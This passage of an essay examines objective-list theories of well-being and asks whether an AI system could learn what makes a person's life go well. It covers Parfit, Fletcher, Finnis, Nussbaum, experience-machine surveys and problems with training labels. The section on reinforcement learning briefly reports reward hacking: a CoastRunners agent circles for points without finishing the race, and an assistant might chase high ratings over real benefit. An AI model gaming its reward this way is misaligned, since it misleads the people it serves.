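# Objective-list accounts of human flourishing and whether a machine could learn what promotes it

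## What an objective list is and what a machine would have to learn

According to an objective list theory of well-being, several distinct goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, make a person's life go well whether or not she wants them. Philosophers usually contrast this theory with hedonism, the view that only pleasant experience is good for people, and desire theory, the view that people do well by getting what they want. Anyone who tries to help another person relies on some answer to this dispute, including engineers who build software that gives advice.

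The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, and this report uses "flourishing" in the same sense. "Non-instrumentally" rules out things worth having only for what they lead to, such as money. "For a person" separates well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver.

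A constituent of well-being is itself part of well-being, while a cause brings constituents about. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, illustrates the difference with two questions about health, what it is and whether smoking is bad for it. Many things are both constituents and causes. Friendship is a constituent on most lists, and friends also help people find work and get through illness. A study that found people with friends live longer would be evidence about friendship as a cause, but it wouldn't show whether friendship is good for people apart from the extra years.

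### Three families of theory

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Appendix I of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divides theories of well-being into three families, and most later writers use or dispute this division.

Hedonism, the oldest of these theories on record, appears in Plato's *Protagoras*. For Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, the value of a pleasure depended on its duration and intensity. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure. It is hard to say what pleasures have in common. Parfit lists slaking a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and finds no sensation they share, only that people want these experiences while having them. On that reading, the best experience need not be pleasant in the everyday sense. Freud, near death, refused painkillers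 because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria, and Parfit's "preference-hedonist" would agree that torment was the better state for him. On any version of hedonism, friendship and knowledge are good only as causes of good experiences.

Desire theorists hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. Economists liked this view because pleasure is hard to measure, while choices seem to reveal preferences. The simple version counts desires that seem irrelevant to a person's own well-being. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease, hoping that he recovers, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger does recover, an unrestricted desire theory implies that Parfit's own life has gone better. Parfit rejects that and turns to desires about one's own life, but even those cannot simply be added up. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that gives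 no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose each morning, and supplies the doses free for life. The sum of your satisfied desires goes up every day, yet hardly anyone would call this a benefit. Parfit therefore prefers versions based on a person's "global" preferences, which are about her life, or some large part of it, considered as a whole. Other desire theorists ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

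Parfit defines objective list theories as holding that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want to have them or avoid them. His examples of good things include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being betrayed or deceived, losing one's liberty or dignity, and taking pleasure in cruelty. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) separates two claims within the view, that there are several basic goods with no single underlying feature and that these goods benefit people regardless of their attitudes to them. Objective list theorists disagree with desire theorists partly about why things are good or bad for people. A desire theorist says that deception is bad for someone because she does not want it, whereas an objective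 list theorist says that people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

Parfit draws a consequence that matters a good deal for machine learning. His versions of hedonism and desire theory are purely descriptive, in that they appeal only to what a person does prefer, or would prefer given full knowledge of the non-evaluative facts. If one of them were true and we knew it, finding out what is good for someone would be a job for psychology, and a perfect record of her informed preferences would finish it. An objective list theorist appeals directly to facts about value, and on that view the same record leaves the question open. (Parfit also floats a composite, on which knowledge or love benefits a person only when she strongly wants it. Philosophers now class such views as hybrid theories.)

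### Which things are good, and why

The three families answer two different questions. Roger Crisp distinguished enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good for them. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) compares the Ten Commandments, a list of wrong acts, with the divine command theory, an account of what makes acts wrong. These two are not rivals. Similarly, Fletcher argues that hedonism and objective lists are enumerative, while desire theory is explanatory because it gives the condition something must meet to be good for a person without listing the things that meet it.

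Hedonism is then a list with one item. Fletcher argues that hedonists, like list theorists, can override people's attitudes, which answers the obvious objection that hedonists respect them. His example is an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to call it good for him, however little he wants it.

Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, makes the related complaint that the threefold scheme conflates two questions: which things are good for people, and why they are good. Three people can agree that pleasure is a constituent of welfare and disagree about why: one thinks it is good because it is pleasant, another because people desire it, and a third because Dionysus made it good. Woodard is less strict than Fletcher about desire theory, allowing that "whatever she desires" could count as an enumeration,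 though not an informative one. A machine with a correct list and no explanation could still give sound advice in familiar cases. It would have no way to judge a new candidate, such as whether an attachment to a chatbot counts as friendship, because a bare list doesn't settle how far each item extends.

Clark, who dismisses Parfit's third family as an "everything else bin", identifies several meanings of "objective" that writers fail to keep apart: not up to the person herself, not a mental state, knowable by others, and a proper matter for others to interfere in. Objective list theorists need only a version of the first, that a good's benefit to someone does not depend on her wanting it. This does not imply that other people can detect the benefit, much less that they may impose it on her.

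### Four lists compared

Philosophers have defended quite different lists. Tollefsen (2020), in *The Good of Play in John Finnis’s Natural Law and Natural Rights*, sets out the seven basic goods that the legal philosopher John Finnis proposed in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives ten central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something. Fletcher's own list has six items. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, PERMA, has the five things he thought his field should study in place of happiness. The table matches the items on these lists by content, sometimes loosely, with the most widely shared goods at the top.

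| Good | Finnis | Nussbaum | Fletcher | Seligman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | Sociability | Affiliation; emotions | Friendship | Relationships |
| Pleasant feeling | — | Within senses, imagination and thought | Pleasure; happiness | Positive emotion |
| Achievement | Play, as restated in 2011 | — | Achievement | Accomplishment |
| Religion or meaning | Religion | Only as freedom of worship | — | Meaning |
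| Life and health | Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | — | — |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought | — | — |
| Beauty and art | Aesthetic experience | Within senses, imagination and thought | — | — |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason | — | — |
| Play | Play | Play | — | — |
| Self-respect | — | Its social bases, within affiliation | Self-respect | — |
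| On one list only | — | Other species; control over one's environment | Virtue | Engagement |

Only relationships appear in every column. The biggest surprise is that health is missing from two, since Finnis, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, treats life and health as something anyone who thinks carefully will see to be desirable. Fletcher points out that all six of his goods contain a pro-attitude, a favourable attitude such as wanting or enjoying. Friendship requires affection, for example, and achievement requires an aim. This lets him answer the worry that something on a list could count as good for a person who doesn't care about it. He probably leaves out health because a person can have a healthy liver, for instance, without having any attitude at all.

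Other gaps reflect differences in how authors classify goods, and authors who classify them differently may still give the same advice. Fletcher suspects that knowledge seems good for people only where it is an achievement or an exercise of intellectual virtue, in which case listing it separately would count it twice. In 2011 Finnis redescribed play as excellence in performance for its own sake, in work as well as games, which moves it close to what Fletcher and Seligman mean by achievement. Autonomy does not appear by name in any of the four columns, though it is on Rice's list and in *The Elements of Well-Being*, alongside pleasure, important knowledge, friendship and significant achievement.

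The lists also differ in purpose. Nussbaum offers her ten items as a minimum that a just society owes its citizens, for political use only and open to revision. She lists opportunities because people may have reasons to decline the things themselves. In her example, the Amish support the right to vote but believe it is wrong to take part in politics. Fletcher wants to identify what well-being itself consists of. He describes his list as only half a theory, since it leaves out what is bad for people, and he assigns no weights to the items.

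### Well-being as a target for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, Gabriel considers whether designers should aim AI systems at this kind of good. He works through six possible targets: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her "interest or well-being", and moral values. Following instructions too literally can cause harm, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. People's behaviour can reveal a preference for things that harm them, as addiction shows. Using informed preferences does not fully solve this problem, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself. Gabriel therefore turns to what is best for her, "objectively speaking".

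He calls this option quasi-empiricist. Nobody can observe a person's interest directly, but researchers can gather data on what people believe constitutes or contributes to their well-being, and on what kinds of things make a human life go well. The second kind of data is not purely empirical, because to collect it a researcher must already have some standard for which lives are going well.

Gabriel also thinks people disagree fairly little about well-being. He argues that they differ fundamentally over which ends it is rational to pursue, but that most accept a core of well-being that varies somewhat across times and places. His examples include food, shelter, safety, good health, schooling, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. The top row of the table supports him. But on most accounts food and shelter are causes of well-being rather than parts of it, and a hedonist, a desire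 theorist and Finnis can all agree that people need food without agreeing on what well-being is. That agreement is very useful in a famine, but less so for someone who already has food and housing and wants to decide how to spend her free time.

Earlier in the paper, Gabriel argues that engineers cannot avoid choosing principles by having a system imitate a moral expert or extract values from the behaviour of very many people. Someone must still decide who the expert is and whose behaviour goes into the data. His argument rests on the distinction between facts and values. People could be mistaken in what they do and believe, so inference from human data cannot by itself settle what they ought to do. He is writing about ethics in general, but the argument also applies to any list whose goods do not depend on what people want.

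Philosophers arguably have no better source. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on well-being concedes that a list can rest only on reflective judgement, but adds that the same is true of hedonism and desire theory. A machine with access to millions of such judgements might therefore do no worse than a philosopher relying on her own. It would still need a way to tell considered judgements from careless ones, and counting opinions does not provide one.

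Gabriel prefers the well-being proposal to the earlier ones because a system built this way would not assist in self-harm and would be less likely to harm third parties. But he finds three gaps in it. It needs a way to handle trade-offs between different people's interests, since theft may benefit the thief. It must also settle whose interests count, including whether those of animals and future generations do. And it may miss things that matter apart from anyone's interest, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. These gaps all concern more than one person's life, and Gabriel does not list the trade-offs among goods within a single life, which a system would face even when advising one person.

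### Four things to learn

Suppose a nurse who works nights tells an AI assistant that she is lonely and does not know how to spend her two free evenings a week. She has drifted away from friends who are awake while she sleeps. The assistant could suggest a choir, a course in art history, long calls with her sister, a television series she loves, an extra shift for the money, or more sleep. To choose well among these, it would have to answer four questions.

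Whether an artificial companion could replace human company for a person depends on which goods are constituents of her well-being. If hedonism is true, company matters for how it feels, so an artificial companion that left her feeling just as good would do just as well. If friendship is itself a constituent, she would be missing something with only the artificial companion, even on evenings when she felt fine.

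A list that includes friendship and health doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. Choir practice might bring someone friends but leave her with less sleep, and so in worse health. There may be no fixed rate for trading one good against another, since the first friend could matter far more than the tenth, and some minimum of sleep could come before everything else.

Ordinary social science can study what causes the goods on the list, such as whether people who join choirs make friends there. Researchers can compare joiners with similar people who did not join, or assign choir places at random. They can do this without a theory of why friendship is good, as long as they can tell when someone has a friend.

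A machine would have to learn what would help a particular person. Joining a choir might bring friends to most people but do nothing for her. She may be shy, hate singing, or work a shift that starts when rehearsal does. An average over thousands of people is only a starting point, and the assistant must ask her for the facts it lacks. A list theorist can also take what she wants seriously without treating it as the whole of her good.

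If a machine is wrong about what flourishing consists of, its advice can be wrong even when its scientific evidence is good. For example, an assistant that treats enjoyment as all there is to flourishing may correctly predict that watching a television series will make for the most enjoyable evening. It will then recommend the series every time, even when something else would contribute more to the person's flourishing.

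### Where the labels come from

Much of machine learning uses labelled examples. To train a system to recognise skin cancer, engineers collect photographs of moles and label each one with the answer, "malignant" or "benign". The system starts with a large set of adjustable numbers that turn a photograph into a guess. A training program measures how far each guess is from the label, adjusts the numbers to bring the next guess closer, and repeats this over thousands of photographs. If training succeeds, the system also does well on moles that were not in the training photographs.

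When the label is a number, such as a score out of ten, a common method is to choose the settings that minimize the average of (prediction − label)². The formula has no term for well-being, so the system learns to predict whatever the label records. This is harmless for moles, because a laboratory can examine the tissue and supply a label that doesn't depend on anyone's hunch, but no laboratory can do the same for the nurse.

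Suppose a system learns from records of how a thousand night workers spent their free evenings, then advises a nurse whether to watch television, join a choir or take an art course. If the label it learns to predict is each worker's rating of the evening at bedtime, it might favour television. If the label is the number of people each worker could ring in a crisis a year later, it might favour the choir. If the label is a score that a panel of philosophers gave each life, it might favour the art course. All three versions of the system could predict their labels very accurately and still give the nurse different advice. Training on ten million records instead of a thousand would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not make the labels better measures of well-being.

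The same difficulty is more acute in reinforcement learning, the method on which Gabriel concentrates. The system tries actions and learns to maximise a reward, a number that represents how good the outcome is. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the reward is usually a measurable proxy. Gabriel cites a system that engineers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. An assistant rewarded for every evening the nurse rated highly might similarly learn to get high ratings without achieving what they were meant to measure.

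Researchers can get decent labels for the question about causes by counting hours of sleep or asking whether two people are still in touch. For the question about constituents, the only available label is somebody's judgement that a life with a given good in it is better for the person living it than the same life without it. Philosophers have tried to test judgements of this form, one good at a time.

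## Thought experiments and the case for each item

To test whether something is good for people in itself, philosophers imagine two lives that differ in that one thing and as little else as possible, then judge which life is better for the person living it. The method resembles a controlled experiment, but its only evidence is these judgments. The most famous cases test two rivals to the objective list, the theories that only pleasure is good for people and that getting what they want is enough. If either theory were true, there would be no need for a list with several items.

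### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version she plugs in for life, forgets having done so, and need not worry about the people outside, because they can use the machines too. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and the machine supplies only the feeling of doing them. A hedonist has to say that life inside the machine is better for her if it gives her more pleasure.

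Most people side with Nozick about the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the case to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. In the 2020 PhilPapers poll, reported in *Survey Results*, about 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers leaned against entering the machine and 13 per cent leaned towards it. Weijers also names more than two dozen authors, including Finnis, who treated the case as a decisive argument.

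But a majority can prefer something that isn't good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about living in contact with reality because it is good for them. That inference fails if something else explains their answers better.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, thinks people may refuse to enter the experience machine because they dislike risk and tend to prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To separate attachment to reality from attachment to the familiar, he ran experiments, published in 2010, in which participants imagined learning that they were already in a machine and could unplug. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to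 stay when their real life would be in a maximum-security prison. That is weak evidence, since most people would do a great deal to avoid prison. Half preferred to stay even when they would have woken up as a millionaire in Monaco, which is stronger evidence.

Basil Smith has a different explanation, which *Experience machine experiments* investigates. Someone who unplugs leaves her relationships behind, and it may be rational to want to keep them. If Smith is right, some who stayed were moved by something like friendship, which is awkward for a hedonist.

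Weijers tried to remove the bias towards what is familiar by asking about a stranger. The stranger, Boris, has spent half his life in an experience machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened inside. In the study, 54.5 per cent of participants said that, for his own sake, Boris should spend the rest of his life in the machine. Weijers concluded that this less biased case gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

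Rowland objects that Boris would have far more fun in the machine. Someone who thinks pleasure and reality are both good for people, but pleasure more so, would send him there too. So Rowland rewrote the case to make Boris equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticises this study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. It also points out that Boris now loses no happiness by living in reality, so even someone nearly certain of hedonism should choose reality for him in case hedonism is false. But Rowland also asked participants to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. These explanations largely answer the first criticism, but the second is harder to dismiss.

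The surveys suggest that many people give reality some weight but would trade it for enough pleasure. Hedonists can accept that people judge this way but deny that they are right. Roger Crisp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, recommends this reply. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a book or a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. They get more pleasure if they believe that books and games are worthwhile in themselves. A hedonist can therefore welcome that belief while holding that it is false.

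Crisp also argues that the way values evolved casts doubt on accomplishment and authenticity as goods in their own right, according to *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), a review of his book *Reasons and the Good*. Ancestors who prized a successful hunt and hated being deceived presumably survived more often, whether or not success and truth were good for them in their own right.

But evolution also explains why people value pleasure. It made sugar pleasant and burns painful, and made us care about both. Crisp needs a reason to trust the judgement that pleasure is good, and that reason can't also support the judgement that accomplishment is good. He could say that a person in agony knows at first hand that agony is bad for her, but many people would say the same about being betrayed. His argument should lower anyone's confidence in a long list of goods, but it doesn't show that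 hedonism is clearly better.

Even if Nozick is right, his case doesn't show whether the person in the tank is missing truth, friendship or achievement. It also doesn't rule out desire theory. She wanted to write a novel, not to have the experience of writing one, so a desire theorist can also say that she is missing something. Desire theory has more trouble with the minority who would love to plug in, since it implies that they would be better off inside.

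### The grass-counter

Desire theorists first have to account for people who don't know what their options are like. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an orphan raised in a monastery can remain a monk or work outside as a cook or gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like, though his life might well have gone better outside. Cases like this lead many desire theorists to appeal to informed desires instead.

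In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man with a gift for mathematics whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows about all her options develops an overriding desire to count the grass on Harvard's lawns. If informed desire determines what is good for her, no other life would be better for her. Many readers find this hard to believe.

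Rawls accepted the conclusion. He thought people would naturally suspect that the man was neurotic, but that if counting grass was simply in his nature, then it was his good. Desire theorists can make the same reply, and it is stronger than it looks. The mathematician enjoys her work, and a list theorist has to count that enjoyment in her favour. If she also had close friends, her life would seem much less sad, even if she counted as much grass as before. Part of what bothers people about the original case may therefore be everything else she lacks. That favours a list with several goods, but it doesn't show that the counting is worthless to her.

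The grass-counter case also bears on systems that predict what a person would want if she were informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theorist should count only the satisfaction of desires the person actually has. Someone who thinks a person would benefit from getting what she would want if informed, even though she doesn't want it now, holds an objective list theory and is using desires to find out what is on the list. On that view, desires are usually helpful evidence, but the grass-counter's desire may be misleading.

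### Self-evidence and Fletcher's two tests

Refuting hedonism and desire theory would not show which goods belong on the list. Finnis argues in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* that the basic goods are self-evident, meaning that nobody can derive their goodness from anything more basic, or needs to. He doesn't mean that people are born knowing it or that everyone agrees. A child has to ask questions and get answers before she can see that knowledge is worth having, but she doesn't infer its value from those experiences.

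Finnis adds an argument against anyone who doubts that knowledge is good. A sceptic who seriously argues that knowledge isn't worth having must think her own claim is true and worth knowing, so she undermines her position by arguing for it. But this doesn't prove that knowledge is good in itself, as Finnis needs it to, because the sceptic might think this particular truth is worth knowing only because it will save people time. There is also no matching argument for the other goods. A person can deny that having a religion is good for people without practising one, for example. If Finnis finds the value of religion self-evident and another careful thinker does not, neither has a further argument to offer the other.

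Fletcher offers a procedure for testing which goods belong on the list. To test whether a good is missing, we imagine two people with identical bundles of goods and add the candidate to one of their lives. If that person now seems better off, this is evidence that the candidate belongs on the list. To test whether a listed good, such as friendship, should be removed, we imagine two lives that are identical except that one has less friendship or none. If the two people seem equally well off, this is evidence for removing friendship.

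In both tests, the judge compares a bundle of goods, G, with the same bundle plus one more thing, X. She judges whether W(G + X) is greater than W(G), where W is how well a life goes for the person living it.

Fletcher treats these verdicts as evidence, though other considerations can defeat it, and suggests two checks. The first is whether something already on the list explains X's appeal. If so, adding X would count the same good twice, which he suspects would happen if knowledge were listed. The second is whether the judge is thinking about what X leads to, and so mistaking a cause of flourishing for a part of it.

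Rowland's survey had almost exactly this design, with contact with reality as X, so Fletcher's tests have the same problem. Adding X to a life means giving up nothing else, so a judge who thinks there is even a small chance that X matters has a reason to prefer the life that contains it. If she has to pick one life, almost any respectable candidate will pass. She needs to be able to answer "no difference", and to give that answer when she means it. The test for intruders can make the opposite error and exclude something that belongs on the list. Losing a tenth friend may seem to make no difference to someone who would be worse off without her only friend. A fair test therefore has to vary how much of X the person already has.

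### Friendship and art

These tests support including friendship on the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shelly Kagan's case of a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain and he never finds out. His experiences are the same in both, yet the first life seems better for him. But the deceived man lacks knowledge of the truth as well as love, so the case doesn't show which of them matters.

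A comparison that better isolates friendship is between a woman with one close friend and a contented hermit who is under no illusions. The hermit enjoys her days just as much and achieves just as much, and neither woman ever needs nursing or a loan. Fewer people will be sure here which woman has the better life. Still, the hermit seems to be missing something, and nothing on Fletcher's list except friendship seems to account for it.

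The case for art is weaker. Fletcher mentions aesthetic appreciation as a candidate but doesn't test it. Suppose two people get equal pleasure from their evenings, one from Schubert's string quartets and the other from hot baths. Many people would say the listener has the better life. But learning to follow a quartet takes years, which makes it an achievement, and concerts are a good way to meet people. To exclude these other goods, imagine that the listener has no training, learns nothing and always listens alone, but the music moves her deeply. If she still seems better off than the bather, art deserves its own place on the list. Some people will think she is better off, but with much less confidence than they have about friendship.

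Comparing whole lives doesn't help isolate the value of a single item. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting to be born must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, and they often take this to show that some pleasures, such as those of art, outrank others. But the oyster also has no friends, knowledge or achievements, so we can't infer anything about art in particular from their choice.

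The uncertainty about art has a limited effect on practical advice, because a list that includes pleasure, achievement and friendship is already enough reason to recommend an art course to most people who would get much out of one.

### Whether health is a constituent

Finnis and Nussbaum list health, while Fletcher and Seligman do not. Imagine two women whose lives match in length, comfort, friendship and work. One was born with a single kidney, which works so well that she never finds out. Giving her a second kidney would make her healthier, in a sense, but it doesn't seem like it would make her life better.

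That example may seem unfair, because people who care about their health are usually thinking of energy, freedom from pain and the ability to climb a flight of stairs. These clearly matter, but energy and pain matter at least partly because of how they feel, and climbing stairs matters mostly because of what it lets people do. Once a judge has applied both of Fletcher's checks, health itself adds little. A perfectionist, who thinks that goods benefit people by developing human nature, could still insist that a well-functioning body is one of these goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also allows that health might be a constituent, though not the only one.

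Whether health is a constituent of flourishing or only a cause of it matters when health competes with something else. If health is only a cause, a night nurse who gives up an hour's sleep for choir practice loses whatever that sleep would have brought her, such as a better mood or a longer life. If health is also a constituent, she loses a little more, because the health itself counted towards her flourishing. A system that scored her mood, years of life and health separately could easily count the same benefit twice.

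Neuroscience News reports that a panel of experts recently classed physical health, income and housing as drivers of well-being, rather than including them in its definition. The study appeared in *Nature Mental Health*, according to *Scientists identify 19 core dimensions of positive mental health* (Dolan, 2026). This fits the verdict about the kidney, but it isn't strong support, because the experts were defining positive mental health and so were unlikely to include physical health.

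The American Psychiatric Association's *Defining Mental Well-Being* gives a definition that looks much like an objective list, with 19 dimensions on which at least 75 per cent of the experts agreed, including meaning, connection, autonomy and happiness. Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova (2021), in *Mental Health Without Well-being*, argue against definitions of this kind. They think that defining mental health as the absence of mental illness requires too little, but that the World Health Organization's definition requires far too much. It defines mental health as a state of well-being in which people realise their potential, work productively and contribute to their community. Many people who seem to function well would fail that standard, and doctors could end up treating ordinary unhappiness as a medical problem.

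Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova propose that mental health consists of the psychological capacities that enable people "to value and engage in life". To value something is to care about it in a lasting way, and to engage in life is to pursue what one values despite setbacks. Depression can take away a person's ability to see value in anything, and severe anxiety can stop her from coping with threats to what she cares about. They compare these capacities to Rawls's primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need whatever their plans are.

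On this view mental health is necessary for well-being but doesn't guarantee it. A mentally healthy person may devote herself to fame and fortune and be no better off for it. *Mental health pluralism* recounts a related case from Simon Keller, in which the victim of a natural disaster copes as maturely as anyone could, so her mental health may be excellent even though her life is going badly.

Fletcher's tests don't work well on a precondition. If one of two women loses the ability to care about anything, she can't keep her friendships or her ambitions, so the lives won't match in other respects. The tests can work for a smaller difference. Suppose two women lead equally happy and successful lives, but one of them would have fallen apart if her husband had died young, which he didn't. The other woman's unused resilience doesn't seem to have made her life any better, which suggests that resilience,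 at least, is valuable for what it makes possible.

*Mental Health Is Psychological Well-Being* (2025) rejects the separation and defends the older view that mental health is the psychological kind of well-being. Some of this dispute may be about words. If psychological well-being includes feeling happy and connected to others, Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova can agree that it is part of a good life but decline to call it mental health.

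It is hard to show that every theory of well-being requires the capacities that make up mental health. Bentham, for example, would have to grant an oyster a little well-being, though it values nothing. Wren-Lewis and Alexandrova call it an "empirical bet" that hedonists, Aristotelians and desire theorists will all find certain capacities fundamental. The bet seems good for human beings leading ordinary lives. An AI assistant could therefore help protect a person's mental health before anyone has settled what belongs on the list, but it would still need some view about the list to help a nurse choose between a choir and an art course.

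### The charge of arbitrariness

Suppose the thought experiments support including pleasure, friendship, achievement and perhaps art. Ben Bradley argues in *Well-Being and Death* (2009) that any such list looks arbitrary. Whatever is on it, we can ask what the items have in common and what principle includes them and excludes everything else.

Fletcher replies that all explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people, and desire theorists can't say much about why getting what one wants is. He grants that desire theorists explain more than he does, since they have one account of why all goods are good. But he thinks that account makes them count too many things as good for people, such as the recovery of a stranger one will never hear of again.

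This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that only list theorists rely on unexplained claims, but it is less convincing as a defence of relying on so many. A hedonist needs one basic good, while Fletcher needs six and has to assume that there are no others. Other things being equal, the simpler theory is better. But if friendship is good for people apart from the pleasure it brings, hedonism is wrong, and its simplicity doesn't make it the better theory. The strength of the objection therefore depends on judgements about particular goods.

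Rice accepts that the goods have no single underlying feature. The workshop draft of Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) shows how such a view can still offer explanations. A list theorist can say that an accomplishment is good for someone simply because it is an accomplishment, and friendship because it is friendship. The same goes for the other items. This is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a particular item belongs on the list.

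The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that all the items could share the feature of advancing well-being, each in its own way. That is true of any correct list. But to use this feature to decide whether attachment to a chatbot belongs on the list, we would already have to know whether such an attachment advances well-being. These replies show that a list of unrelated goods could be true, but they don't provide a rule for adding to it.

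Hedonists and desire theorists also depend on reflective judgement, as the same entry points out. A good argument can still help someone see what she had missed or show that a judgement is mistaken. Hedonists hope to show this about the judgement that life in the experience machine would be worse.

### Using the judgements as labels

If engineers trained a system on such judgements, how much it valued reality would depend heavily on how they worded the questions. About 84 per cent of Weijers's participants chose reality in Nozick's version, compared with about 45 per cent when the question was about Boris. When Rowland made Boris equally happy either way, 90 per cent chose reality.

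Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people who answer these questions are weighing one thing against another, not reporting what they think is valuable. Suppose a respondent gives contact with reality a value of r and the machine's extra pleasure a value of p, and nothing else influences her. If she refuses to plug in, this shows only that r is greater than p. If she plugs in, r could be zero, or it could be large but smaller than p. Researchers could learn more by asking her about many machines, each with a different amount of extra pleasure, and letting her answer "no difference" when the amount is zero. They could then estimate how much she values reality, but her answers would not show whether she is right to value it that much.

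Hiring philosophers as judges may not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a 2018 study in which Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople, and found the philosophers only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople rejected part of the story or added something to it. Some philosophers declined to plug in because of their families, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Philosophers have also read the textbooks that present the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism, so their answers may not be independent of one another.

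Better questions would not remove every disagreement. Play, which Finnis lists, may be good only because it is pleasant and sometimes an achievement, and judges who apply the double-counting check will differ about whether it has any further value. Religion is harder still, because Finnis thinks of it as harmony with some greater-than-human source of meaning, so its value seems to depend partly on whether such a source exists. Believers and atheists could label it differently while agreeing about everything else that makes a life go well.

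When judges consider virtue, which is on Fletcher's list, they have to set aside their moral approval of the person and consider only whether being virtuous is good for her. That is difficult even for philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one of Aristotle's main arguments for the life of virtue seems to confuse what is morally good with what is good for the person.

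If 60 per cent of the judges thought religion was good for people and 40 per cent thought it was not, a system trained on the average of these labels might learn that religion has a value of 0.6. None of the judges believes religion has that value, and the number would change if the engineers recruited more judges in Texas and fewer in Sweden. It would be better to record who disagreed and why. An assistant could then recommend friendship to the nurse with some confidence, but ask her what she thinks about religion before suggesting an evening at church.

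## Human nature, needs and capabilities as a basis for the list

People's judgements about imaginary lives change with the wording of the question, so it would help to base the list on something firmer, and facts about human beings are the obvious candidate. A botanist can find out what makes an oak thrive without asking anyone's opinion, and a machine that had read all of biology and psychology might be able to do the same for people. Philosophers have been trying to derive the human good from human nature since Aristotle.

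### Aristotle's function argument

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that calling happiness the highest good is a platitude. To say something more definite, he asks what the function of a human being is. Boise State University's *The Function Argument (Ethics I.7)* (2021) lays out his reasoning in numbered premises. Shortened, and with the last steps filled in from Aristotle's text, it runs:

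1. What is good for a thing depends on its distinctive function.
2. Carpenters and shoemakers have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet.
3. It would be absurd for all of these to have functions and for human beings to have none, so human beings have one too.
4. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, so the distinctive human function must be the activity of reason.
5. A thing achieves its good by performing its function well, so the human good is a life of reasoning and acting well.

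The third step is weak. A shoemaker's function is to make what his customers want, and an eye's function is what it does for the body, but a whole person has no customers and is not an organ of anything. The fourth step is just as weak, because some things that only humans do, such as mathematics, are good, while others, such as writing ransom notes, are bad. A machine could compile a complete list of what only humans do without learning which of those activities promote flourishing.

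The standard objection, which P. Glassen raised in 1957, concerns the first step. According to *aristotle and immoralism* (2005), Aristotle asked what is good for a human being, but his argument seems to answer the question "What is a good human being?" The shift is easy to miss in the text. In the translation in Cleveland State University's *Book 1*, Aristotle says that for a flute-player "the good and the 'well-done'" reside in the function. A good flute-player is one who plays well, but playing well may still be bad for him, for example if it injures his wrists.

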